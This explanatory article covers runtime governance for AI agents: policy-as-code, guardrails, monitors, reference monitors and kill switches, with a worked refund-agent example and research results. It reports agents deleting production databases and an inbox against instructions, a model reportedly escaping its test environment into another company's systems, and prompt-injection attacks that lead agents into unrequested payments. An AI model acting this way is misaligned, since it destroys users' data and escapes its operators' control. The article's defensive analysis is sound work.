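# Governance-as-code, runtime guardrails, monitoring and kill switches for AI agents

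## What governance-as-code, guardrails, monitors and kill switches are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. Agents now send emails, change records, run code and spend money without a person approving each step, so the organisations that deploy them need controls that act while the agents run. Governance-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a form that software can apply to its agents. Runtime guardrails apply such rules to actions as they come up. Monitors watch running agents and flag concerning behaviour. A kill switch stops an agent and keeps it stopped.

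Demand for these controls grew in 2026 as companies gave agents wider access and some agents did damage with it. Anthropic now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

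### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same steps. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something, such as send an email or issue a refund. The program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of its reasoning, actions and results during a task.

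Engineers call the program surrounding the model a harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between the model's output and external action, and separates it from the environment, meaning the files, databases and websites in which the agent acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) instead uses the word for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Instructions and guardrails behave very differently, so Liu's definition is more useful here. Besides the model, harness, tools and environment, an agent has credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens its tools use to log in to other systems.

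For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and replies. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. The agent's credentials are a login for the mailbox and order database and a key for the payment provider. A customer writes that a $340 coat arrived torn. The harness places the email in the prompt, and the model returns a call to the order tool. The harness runs the call and adds the order record to the prompt, which confirms the price and delivery date. The model then returns a call to refund $340.

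At that moment no money has moved. The call is a piece of text, and it becomes a payment only if the harness passes it on with the shop's key. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, bases its design on this fact. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model can affect the outside world only through the program that invokes its tools, so the control belongs at that boundary. AWS sells this type of control, but the observation holds for any agent with this structure.

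### Instruction and enforcement

The shop could write its $200 rule into the prompt, telling the model to get a manager's approval for larger refunds. Or it could have software check the rule between the model and the payment provider. A policy engine is a program that takes a proposed action and its context and returns a verdict under the written policy. Here it would compare the refund amount with $200 and look for a recorded approval. An enforcement point, the place in the system where the verdict takes effect, would then let the call through or hold it back.

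The sentence in the prompt only makes an unapproved $340 refund less likely. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a model may overlook an instruction, misread it, or follow a contrary one that an attacker has hidden in an email (a prompt injection), and that nothing then prevents the action. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan have ties to Kyvvu, a vendor in this field. Baracaldo (2026), an IBM researcher, independently reaches the same view in *From Alignment to Access Control*. Baracaldo calls relying on prompt instructions "Pretty Please" policy enforcement and says it is popular because it is easy, since anyone can type any rule into a prompt.

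Reported accidents fit the argument. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions against destructive commands. The customer, identified as Crane in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, said that the hosting company, Railway, allowed the deletion without any confirmation. Railway later restored the data. These accounts come largely from the people who lost the data. The press quoted both agents' confessions at length, but a model's answer to an accusing question is poor evidence of why it acted.

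*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a controlled comparison using an agent on a simulated airline service desk. The agent was told to follow the airline's written rules, but the booking tools executed any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of 250 trials. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had raised an error, so an operator reading along would have seen no sign of a problem. The researchers then added four short programs that read each proposed change and the current booking data, and rejected changes that broke a rule. Success rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 new trials gave nearly the same gain.

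Almost all of that gain came from one of the four checks, the one on cancellations. It is unclear how much a current agent would benefit, because GPT-4o mini is far behind the agents of late 2026 and a run with the stronger GPT-5.2 (61.2% without the checks, 71.6% with them) has not been replicated. The mechanism does carry over to other models, since a rejected call does not execute, whichever model proposed it. A rule has to be enforced somewhere, but that can be in the tool itself. In the retail part of the same benchmark, the tools already refused forbidden requests, and additional checks added little.

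Commercial products mix the two approaches. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that five depend on the model following its prompt, including the rules files of the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor. Rules written by end users tend to go into the prompt, while developers' rules tend to be enforced by software that returns the same verdict every time. Buyers may have trouble finding out which approach a product uses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agentic systems, starts from the premise that it is unclear what guardrails such systems have.

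Leaving a rule in the prompt is sometimes the right choice. The shop can enforce a refund limit with a hard control, but it may also want its agent to be courteous without flattering customers, which nobody can write as a comparison of numbers. Baracaldo treats flattery by models as a case where probabilistic methods are the best available, and objects to them mainly where a hard control exists and the developer has not used it.

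Enforcement mechanisms also differ in how separate they are from the agent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that many guardrails are part of the agent's own code, so an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them, and the organisation cannot update or audit them separately. Even a control outside the model may cover only some of the agent's tools. The Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, but Bolin notes that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

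### Where a control can act

A task gives the shop several chances to intervene, from the set-up of the agent to the clean-up after a mistake.

| Point in the task | What a control can do | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Limit the agent's tools and credentials | The payment key permits refunds but no other transfers |
| Before an action | Allow, deny, delay, escalate or change a tool call | The $340 refund waits for a manager |
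| During the run | Watch the trajectory and flag behaviour | Nine refunds to one customer in an hour raise an alert |
| After someone notices harm | Halt the agent, withdraw its credentials, repair what is repairable | Staff stop the agent and cancel its payment key |

The early limits make the later ones easier. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that filtering actions at runtime usually cannot make an agent safe if it starts with broad access to tools. Koch proposes placing a rule at the second point in the table only if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and the harm is hard to undo. An approval threshold for purchases meets these conditions, as would the shop's $200 limit. Koch leaves the fair ranking of suppliers, which does not meet them, to design, audits and human review. The method is a proposal that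 Koch has applied to an invented purchasing agent but not tested in a real organisation.

### The controls and their origins

Governance-as-code means writing an organisation's rules for its agents as versioned, tested, machine-readable policy that software enforces and logs. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* traces the idea to infrastructure-as-code in cloud computing. Engineers described the server setup they wanted in a file, kept the file under version control and let software configure the servers to match, instead of doing it by hand. Policy-as-code applied the same method to rules, such as who may open a database, using languages like Rego, from the policy engine Open Policy Agent. Governance-as-code uses the same tools for rules about agents.

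Testing is an important part of that definition because a rule as coded can differ from the stated requirement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the documentation for the policy language of its agent service, gives the example of a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule printed underneath permits only amounts below 500. Since the service refuses whatever no rule permits, it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A test at the boundary would expose the mistake, and version control would record who corrected it. For the refund agent, the tests should check that a $200 refund passes and a $200.01 refund waits.

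Governance-as-code relies on runtime guardrails to stop an agent's actions. Koch defines these guardrails as mechanisms that intervene during execution by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. Many guardrails apply fixed rules through a policy engine. Others use a reviewer model, a second AI model that judges an agent's proposed action or recent behaviour. A reviewer model could consider whether the torn-coat email is plausible, which no fixed rule can settle, but its verdict may be wrong or may change from one run to the next.

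A monitor is a system that watches running agents and flags behaviour, whether or not it can block anything. Unlike a check on single actions, it can look across an agent's whole trajectory. For example, nine refunds of $190 may each be within the shop's limit but look odd together. If the monitor can only raise an alert, the money may be gone before anyone reads the alert.

A kill switch lets an authorised person or system halt an agent and prevent it from continuing. Factories and stock exchanges have older versions. The emergency stop on an industrial machine latches, so the machine stays stopped until someone resets the button and deliberately starts it again. US exchanges adopted automatic market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index now pauses trading for 15 minutes. An agent's kill switch may have a human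 trigger, an automatic one or both.

A model can disregard anything written in its prompt, so a sentence there is not a guardrail, and typing "stop" to an agent is not a kill switch. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, which says it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the host computer. Her earlier messages had only added text to the prompt, while killing the processes shut down the agent's loop.

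### How to measure a control

Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, 20 of them improper, and a reviewer model flags 15 of the 20. Its recall, the share of harmful actions that a control catches, is 75%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 proper refunds, its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a control flags, is 5%. Even at that rate, 49 of the 64 flags the manager receives are false alarms, because proper refunds greatly outnumber improper ones.

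Suppose the shop has a second agent, which pays refunds through an older system, and those refunds never reach the reviewer model. This agent issues 250 refunds in the same month, five of them improper. The control's coverage, the share of agent activity that reaches it, is now 1,000 out of 1,250, or 80%. It has caught 15 of the shop's 25 improper refunds, so its recall drops from 75% to 60% even though the reviewer model hasn't changed. Published recall figures generally come from test sets in which every case reaches the control, so a deployment with gaps in coverage will have lower recall than the published figure.

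When a control breaks down, it either fails closed, refusing all requests until it is available again, or fails open, letting them through. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that a bug in one of their checks would not block legitimate bookings, which was sensible in an experiment on a simulated airline. At the shop, failing closed would leave customers waiting for refunds until the policy engine was running again, while failing open would send the $340 to the customer with no manager involved.

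## Turning written rules into executable policy

The shop's handbook might include the rule "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval." Employees can follow it because they know who the managers are and what counts as approval. A policy engine has only the data that the harness sends it. Before anyone writes code, someone at the shop has to decide whether the limit applies to each refund or to each order, which record proves that a manager agreed, and what happens to the refund while it awaits approval.

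### From a sentence to a control

Koch proposes five steps for making such decisions. The shop first identifies the objective behind the sentence, which here is to prevent large losses from mistaken or fraudulent refunds. It then rewrites the rule as a control tuple, a list of seven parts that Koch writes as ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩.

| Part | Meaning | In the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The refund agent |
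| x | The kind of action | Issuing a refund |
| r | What the rule protects | The shop's account with the payment provider |
| φ | The condition | The amount is at most $200, or a manager has approved this refund |
| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise escalate |
| ε | The evidence to keep | A log entry that includes the approval |
| o | Who answers for the rule | The head of customer service |

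The handbook sentence gives no hint of the last two rows. For the decision, Koch also offers the option of only logging the action.

The third step is to score how well the rule suits enforcement at runtime, using a rubric with six criteria. A rule scores higher if it is clear-cut, requires little social or ethical judgement, and depends on facts that software can observe before the action. It also scores higher if mistakes are hard to undo, only a check before the action can prevent the harm, and a log can show plainly what the control did. The refund rule does well on all six. For example, the amount is in the tool call, the approval is in the shop's records, and money is hard to get back from a customer. Koch gives no weights or pass mark, so two reviewers could score a borderline rule differently.

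Next, the shop assigns the rule to one or more layers: governance objectives, design, runtime, or assurance (logs and audits). Many rules need several. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent may order only from approved vendors, so the designers limit the vendor directory it can see, and software checks the vendor's ID before each order. Ambiguous decisions with a large impact go to a person by default. Finally, the shop makes sure that somebody keeps a log as evidence and that a person is responsible for the rule.

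### The refund rule in code

Here is the refund rule in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package shop.refunds

default verdict := "deny"

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount <= 200
}

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > 200
    manager_approved
}

verdict := "escalate" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
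    input.amount > 200
    not manager_approved
}

manager_approved if input.approval.role == "manager"
```

Each block gives a verdict that applies if every line inside it is true. The `default` line makes the engine refuse any call that no block covers. When the agent proposes the $340 refund for the torn coat, the harness sends the engine this input:

```json
{"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "A-1047", "amount": 340, "approval": null}
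```

The amount is above 200 and there is no approval, so the verdict is "escalate" and the enforcement point holds the refund for a manager. The log entry keeps the input, the verdict and the version of the policy that produced it:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z",
  "policy": "shop.refunds",
  "policy_version": "v14",
  "input": {"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "A-1047", "amount": 340, "approval": null},
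  "verdict": "escalate"
}
```

This policy passes the boundary tests at $200 and $200.01. In the next test, a manager has approved a $215 refund on a different order, and a bug in the harness attaches that approval to the coat.

```rego
package shop.refunds_test

import data.shop.refunds

test_approval_for_another_order if {
    refunds.verdict == "escalate" with input as {
        "tool": "issue_refund",
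        "order": "A-1047",
        "amount": 340,
        "approval": {"role": "manager", "order": "B-2210", "amount": 215}
    }
}
```

The test fails, because the policy returns "allow". The tuple required approval of this refund, but the code only checks that a manager approved something. Two more lines close the gap:

```rego
manager_approved if {
    input.approval.role == "manager"
    input.approval.order == input.order
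    input.approval.amount == input.amount
}
```

The rule still depends on reliable input, so the harness should take the approval from the shop's own records, never from the agent's account. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies this principle in a compiler that turns policy documents into checks on tool calls. The checks accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user agreed has no effect. They also treat an approval as used up after one attempt. The shop's policy cannot do that yet because it has no memory of earlier calls.

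In Cedar, the language AWS uses in its agent service, a policy is a set of `permit` and `forbid` rules. It permits a request only if at least one `permit` matches and no `forbid` does. There is no third verdict, so the harness would have to treat a refusal as the cue to ask a manager. In return, Cedar offers stronger checking than unit tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cedar's symbolic compiler can compare two policies over every possible request and produce a concrete example where they differ.

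### Translation by language models

Writing such code by hand is slow and takes expertise, so researchers have tried using language models to write it. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write policies for 228 software projects on GitHub, based on each project's code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the policies passed the validator for their language. But the Cedar policies gave the expected answer to only 82.0–86.5% of test requests, and the Rego policies to 76.3–80.2%. Another model wrote the test requests, and human reviewers found mistakes in some of them, so bad tests may account for some of the mismatches.

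The projects' own policies, written by human developers, also often failed validation, at rates of 40.6–55.7% depending on the language. Projects needed only five rules and a combined five stars and forks to be included in the sample, so some of these policies may be unfinished.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), both at Apple, compared two ways of using Claude to turn 372 access rules into Rego. A single prompt produced fully correct code for 15.3% of the rules. A longer pipeline first extracted the parts of each rule, such as the person, action, resource and condition, and then checked and repaired the code. It produced fully correct code for 50.3% of the rules.

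Most of that difference came from rules for which the single prompt returned no code. On the 77 rules where both methods produced code, the single prompt's was correct for 74.0% and the pipeline's for 90.9%. Code counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker and passed automatically generated tests. The pipeline derives its tests from its own reading of the rule, so code based on a misreading could pass.

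Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list the first four errors in this table as typical. Yu and colleagues found the other two. The examples apply all six to the shop.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "The agent may refund orders delivered in the last 30 days" becomes permission to refund any order |
| Role in place of a person | "The assigned manager must approve" becomes approval by any manager |
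| Missing prohibition | "Never refund gift cards" produces no rule, and a general permission for refunds covers them |
| No default refusal | A call that no rule covers gets no verdict, and the harness may let it through |
| Deadlock | "Verify the customer before doing anything" blocks the tool that verifies customers |
| Inverted condition | "Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment" becomes a ban on requesting payment of overdue bills |

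A missing prohibition is easy to overlook because, if the policy refuses by default, the forbidden action stays blocked until somebody adds a rule that permits it. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's comparison, eight rules needed a prohibition. The single prompt produced a working one for three of them, and the pipeline did so for seven.

Vatsa and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted a policy as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy. A model working directly from the requirements succeeded in 66.0% of 200 cases, and the same model succeeded in 89.0% with their system. The system splits the requirements into small pieces and has a person or a second model approve each one before any policy is written.

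One example shows why this review comes first. A rule is meant to let band members download tracks from their own band's album. If the code gives each user a role called "band member", a member of any band can download them. Later checks use the same vocabulary, so they can't detect the mistake.

Ambiguous sentences cause some of these errors, but models also lose information when they work from their own prose. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a round-trip test on 587 AWS policies, in which a model explains a policy in words and then rebuilds it from the explanation alone. Vatsa and colleagues report that policies rebuilt in this kind of test had equivalence rates of 45.8% for models without step-by-step reasoning and 93.7% for reasoning models.

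Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report the best figure in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their system translated 714 sentences, and they judged 95.7% of the translations faithful to the source, without knowing which of several competing methods had produced each one. The system also turns every rule back into English and has a model check whether the original sentence states that rule. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. In an earlier system by the same group, tests of the policy's structure caught only 9.2% of deliberately planted errors.

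Most of these studies concern access to files and records. Yu and colleagues, at the company Corners, translated rules for agents on a retail desk and on the simulated airline desk that Reddy and colleagues also used. A fairly small model proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules. Automatic checks found structural defects in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail rules. Some rules relied on an argument that the tool doesn't have, and one retail rule would have blocked the tools that identify the customer, so no conversation could have started. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake. In a separate trial with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The checks take little computation because they need only the rule, the list of tools and two small tables.

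### Policy-as-Prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) turns written rules into instructions for a reviewer model rather than into code. A model extracts security rules from documents that software teams already have, such as product requirements, technical designs and source code, and sorts them into allowed inputs, forbidden inputs, allowed outputs and forbidden outputs. A second model checks the result, and the system adds examples from the documents and converts this "policy tree" into a prompt. Security engineers approve, reject or edit the prompt before use. The reviewer model then labels each input or output as within bounds or not, with a reason, and software allows it, blocks it or raises an alert.

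Kholkar and Ahuja, of the data-storage company Pure Storage, tested the method on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. Engineers wrote reference policies by hand. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the reference rules for human resources and 19.4% for the security centre. Three other models found between 2.8% and 17.8%. A rule the model misses at this stage never reaches the prompt unless an engineer notices that it is missing.

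Kholkar and Ahuja tested enforcement on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. GPT-4o correctly labelled 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs for the human resources application, and 70% of inputs and 68% of outputs for the security centre. They consider this highly effective as a first line of defence. The figures don't support that judgement very well, because accuracy combines missed violations with false alarms and the paper doesn't separate them. Newer models would probably do better, but enforcement would still have the weaknesses of relying on a prompted model.

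*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the reviewer model a narrower job. Its compiler turns a policy into yes-or-no questions about each tool call that would change a database, such as whether a customer made a booking within the last 24 hours. It also writes a rule for when to allow calls to each tool. A person can check these questions more easily than a general instruction to follow the policy.

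### Review, testing and release

A policy can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the shop changes its tools, prices or staff. Under version control, anyone changing the refund policy would propose an edit to the rule and its tests, and the rule's owner would compare both with the handbook sentence. Vatsa and colleagues' system supports this by tagging each piece of a policy with its source sentence, so when a requirement changes, people need to review only the affected pieces.

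Many teams manage their agents' instructions less carefully. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in 10,008 public repositories. About 58% had not changed since they were added, partly because many were new, and 10.1% were exact copies of files in independent repositories. Most such files contain prompts rather than enforced policy, but a company that copies rules between projects without tracking them will have the same problem when it writes them in Rego.

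Madatha, who works for the IT company Happiest Minds, proposes identifying each approved file by a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character of the file. Software can then refuse to install a file whose hash does not match an approved one.

Unit tests check invented cases, so a new version should also be tested on recorded ones. The shop could run last month's refunds through it and list every refund whose verdict changes. Yu and colleagues caught the inverted rule about overdue bills this way. The rule had passed all their structural checks, but when they replayed recorded conversations from a telephone company's simulated help desk, it refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Replay cannot test a rule on actions that nobody recorded, or show how a live agent would change course after a refusal.

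The new version can then go live in stages. Koch's log-only option suits the first stage, in which the engine records what it would have decided and blocks nothing. If those decisions look right, the shop can enforce the policy on a small share of refunds, then on all of them. If something goes wrong, staff can roll back to the previous version, which stops further mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid. Each entry in the decision log needs a version number so that staff can find every refund the faulty version allowed.

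The log has to record both allowed and refused actions, and TechTarget notes that such records also help with legal duties. In Madatha's design, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain in a way an auditor can see. Policy-as-Prompt needs the same discipline because editing a prompt can change verdicts just as editing code can, but Kholkar and Ahuja leave versioning and regression tests for future work.

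### What code can and cannot capture

Koch's rubric gives very different results for different rules in the shop's handbook.

| Rule | Can software see the facts in time? | Is the rule crisp? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval | Yes | Yes | Runtime check |
| Nobody may approve a refund they requested | Yes, if everyone has their own login | Yes | Runtime check |
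| The agent may read only the current customer's orders | Yes | Yes | Credentials and a runtime check |
| Compensation should be proportionate to the fault | In part, from photos and emails | No | A person's decision, below a fixed ceiling |
| Treat customers fairly | No, it takes a comparison of many refunds | No | Regular audits |

The second row is an example of separation of duties. One line of code can enforce it by requiring the approver and the requester to have different user IDs. Limits and permissions also take one line each.

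Yu and colleagues' results mostly support the idea that such rules work well in code. Their compiled rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. They measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the figures show compliance only with the clauses in that set, not with the whole policy.

Clear rules can still fail, usually for mundane reasons such as being left out of the compiled policy or not matching the agent's tools. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 were of two clear clauses that the compiler had never encoded, one on where refund money may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. In the airline test, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a block on the tool that changes flights. The same tool also handles cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy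 permits, so the block prevented legitimate upgrades.

When duties are vaguer, the programmer has to choose a meaning. The airline's policy told the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes. Software could check for the yes, but not whether the agent had listed the details properly. The researchers also had to decide whether one yes could cover several changes that the agent announced together. The agent without controls broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own yes, but in only 36.8% if one yes is enough, so nearly half of the apparent violations depend on that decision.

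In a simulated bank, an agent was required to make only changes the customer had asked for. The code counted a payment as requested if the customer had named the payee or paid them before. Under attack, the agent made payments prompted by hidden instructions in 8 of 288 trials, and the code allowed them because the payees were already in the account's history. No money reached the attacker, but the customer hadn't asked for these payments.

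Broadening a rule's condition can prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. In a simulated workplace chat, one compiled rule never took effect, and the compiler replaced its condition with a broader one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 trials to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which the hand-coded rules were already active, and their policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. They work at Sondera, which develops agent controls, and they present this result as evidence of wider coverage. But they did not measure whether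 the agent could still do its job, and a policy that blocks almost every attempted change may simply be too strict. They warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

Some meaning is lost because of the policy language. Habib and colleagues' system records whether a sentence used "must" or "should" and whether the rule had a condition, but the policy engine's language can express neither. The compiler keeps this information as comments, which the engine ignores. A "should" therefore becomes as binding as a "must", and a conditional permission applies in all circumstances. A stricter setting leaves out conditional permissions, so the engine refuses those requests even when the condition holds.

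Koch argues that duties such as fairness and proportionality need judgement about context, and that fixed rules cannot replace that judgement without badly simplifying the duty. If the shop capped compensation for a cosmetic fault at 20% of the price, the rule would allow too much for a loose thread on a winter coat and too little for a stain on a wedding dress the day before the wedding. The shop would do better to enforce a ceiling in code, such as the price of the order, and let a person choose the amount below it. A comment above the rule can quote the handbook's sentence on proportionality so that readers don't mistake the ceiling for the whole duty.

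## Checking each action before it runs

The shop's refund policy has no effect until software consults it before each refund.

### One refund, step by step

The $340 refund for the torn coat goes through six steps:

1. Interception: the model returns the refund call, and the harness passes it to the enforcement point instead of the payment provider.
2. Context: the enforcement point looks up the facts that the policy needs, such as the order record and any manager's approval, in the shop's own systems.
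3. Evaluation: the policy engine compares the call and these facts with the rules.
4. Verdict: the engine returns "escalate", so the enforcement point holds the refund and notifies a manager.
5. Execution: once the manager approves, the enforcement point repeats steps 2 to 4, gets "allow" and sends the refund to the payment provider with the shop's key.
6. Log: the enforcement point records the call, the facts, the policy version, each verdict and the provider's reply.

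Step 5 repeats the check because facts can change while the request waits for the manager. For example, a colleague might refund the same coat by phone. The enforcement point must also send exactly the call that it checked. If the agent could edit the amount after approval, the shop could pay a different refund from the one the manager approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

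### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists call this kind of gatekeeper a reference monitor. James Anderson's 1972 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force described a monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another resource, and set three requirements for it. The system must invoke the monitor every time, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test in full.

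The shop already breaks the invocation rule because its second agent pays refunds through an older system that bypasses the policy engine. It would also break the rule if the refund agent could run code on a machine that holds the payment key, since that code could contact the payment provider directly.

Tampering is a risk if, for example, the agent can write to the folder that holds the refund policy. Size is less of a problem for a policy engine with a few pages of rules. A reviewer model cannot meet the size requirement, because nobody can read through its billions of learned parameters and work out how it will treat every input.

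Bandara and colleagues would rather put the rules inside the agent, as they propose in *Think Before You Act* (not the paper of the same title that compiles policies into yes-or-no questions). Before each consequential action, their agent consults a layered set of rules in its own reasoning, then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. They cite research finding that employees follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when somebody enforces them from outside. Based on their own case studies, they claim that agents also comply more consistently this way.

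They also concede that their agent has the usual weaknesses of rules in a prompt and does not retain the rules between sessions. This kind of reasoning may well reduce the number of bad calls an agent proposes. But the research on employees has little relevance to an enforcement point, which works whether or not the agent is willing to comply.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that software applies while an agent runs. The shop's rule would look like this:

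```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check
    amount_over_200
    !manager_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here the moment before the agent issues a refund. It can also be a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check lists predicates, which are short functions that return true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate is true, the enforcement follows. It can ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model re-examine its plan. The last option is weaker than the others because it depends on the model's judgement again.

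AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule, so an AgentSpec policy is a list of known dangers. The shop's Rego policy instead blocks any action it doesn't explicitly allow. AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and intercepts the function that carries out each turn of the agent's loop.

Wang and colleagues first tested the language on a coding agent with RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. They wrote a rule for each category. The agent planned programs for 422 of the instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Acting as the user, the researchers then reviewed the flagged code, let 58 programs through as harmless and stopped the other 275.

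The paper claims that AgentSpec catches over 90% of risky code. The counts for the 25 categories give 79% if every planned program is included, and 91% if two categories are excluded because inspection showed that the agent had not written the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The rules flagged only 3 of those 25 programs.

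The researchers used a tenth of the risky cases to develop rules and the rest to test them, which reduces the danger of fitting the rules to the test. But both sets of cases come from the same categories, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules handle risks that nobody had listed. RedCode-Exec also contains no harmless instructions, so the experiment could not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

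A second experiment did measure how rules affect success on safe tasks. It used SafeAgentBench, in which an agent controlling a robot receives household tasks, some of them dangerous. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 78.57% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule prevented 96 dangerous scenarios by letting the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to wet, such as houseplants. The team also tested a self-driving system, using rules from earlier work on the same traffic violations, and it obeyed the law in all eight scenarios.

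The checks took little time. Reading in a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent and 1.11 for the robot. An average run lasted 25.4 seconds for the coding agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot. These figures exclude time spent waiting for a person's answer or for a model to re-examine its plan.

### Progent: a policy for each task

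*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task requires. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

No one could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs tools for reading email and posting to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy.

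Progent then has to decide whether to accept the change. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If A(P) stands for all the calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing new. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

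Later in the example, the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The instruction might cause the model that writes the policies to add a tool for sending email. The solver would still classify the addition as an expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, chat, travel and office work, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents were about as useful for ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

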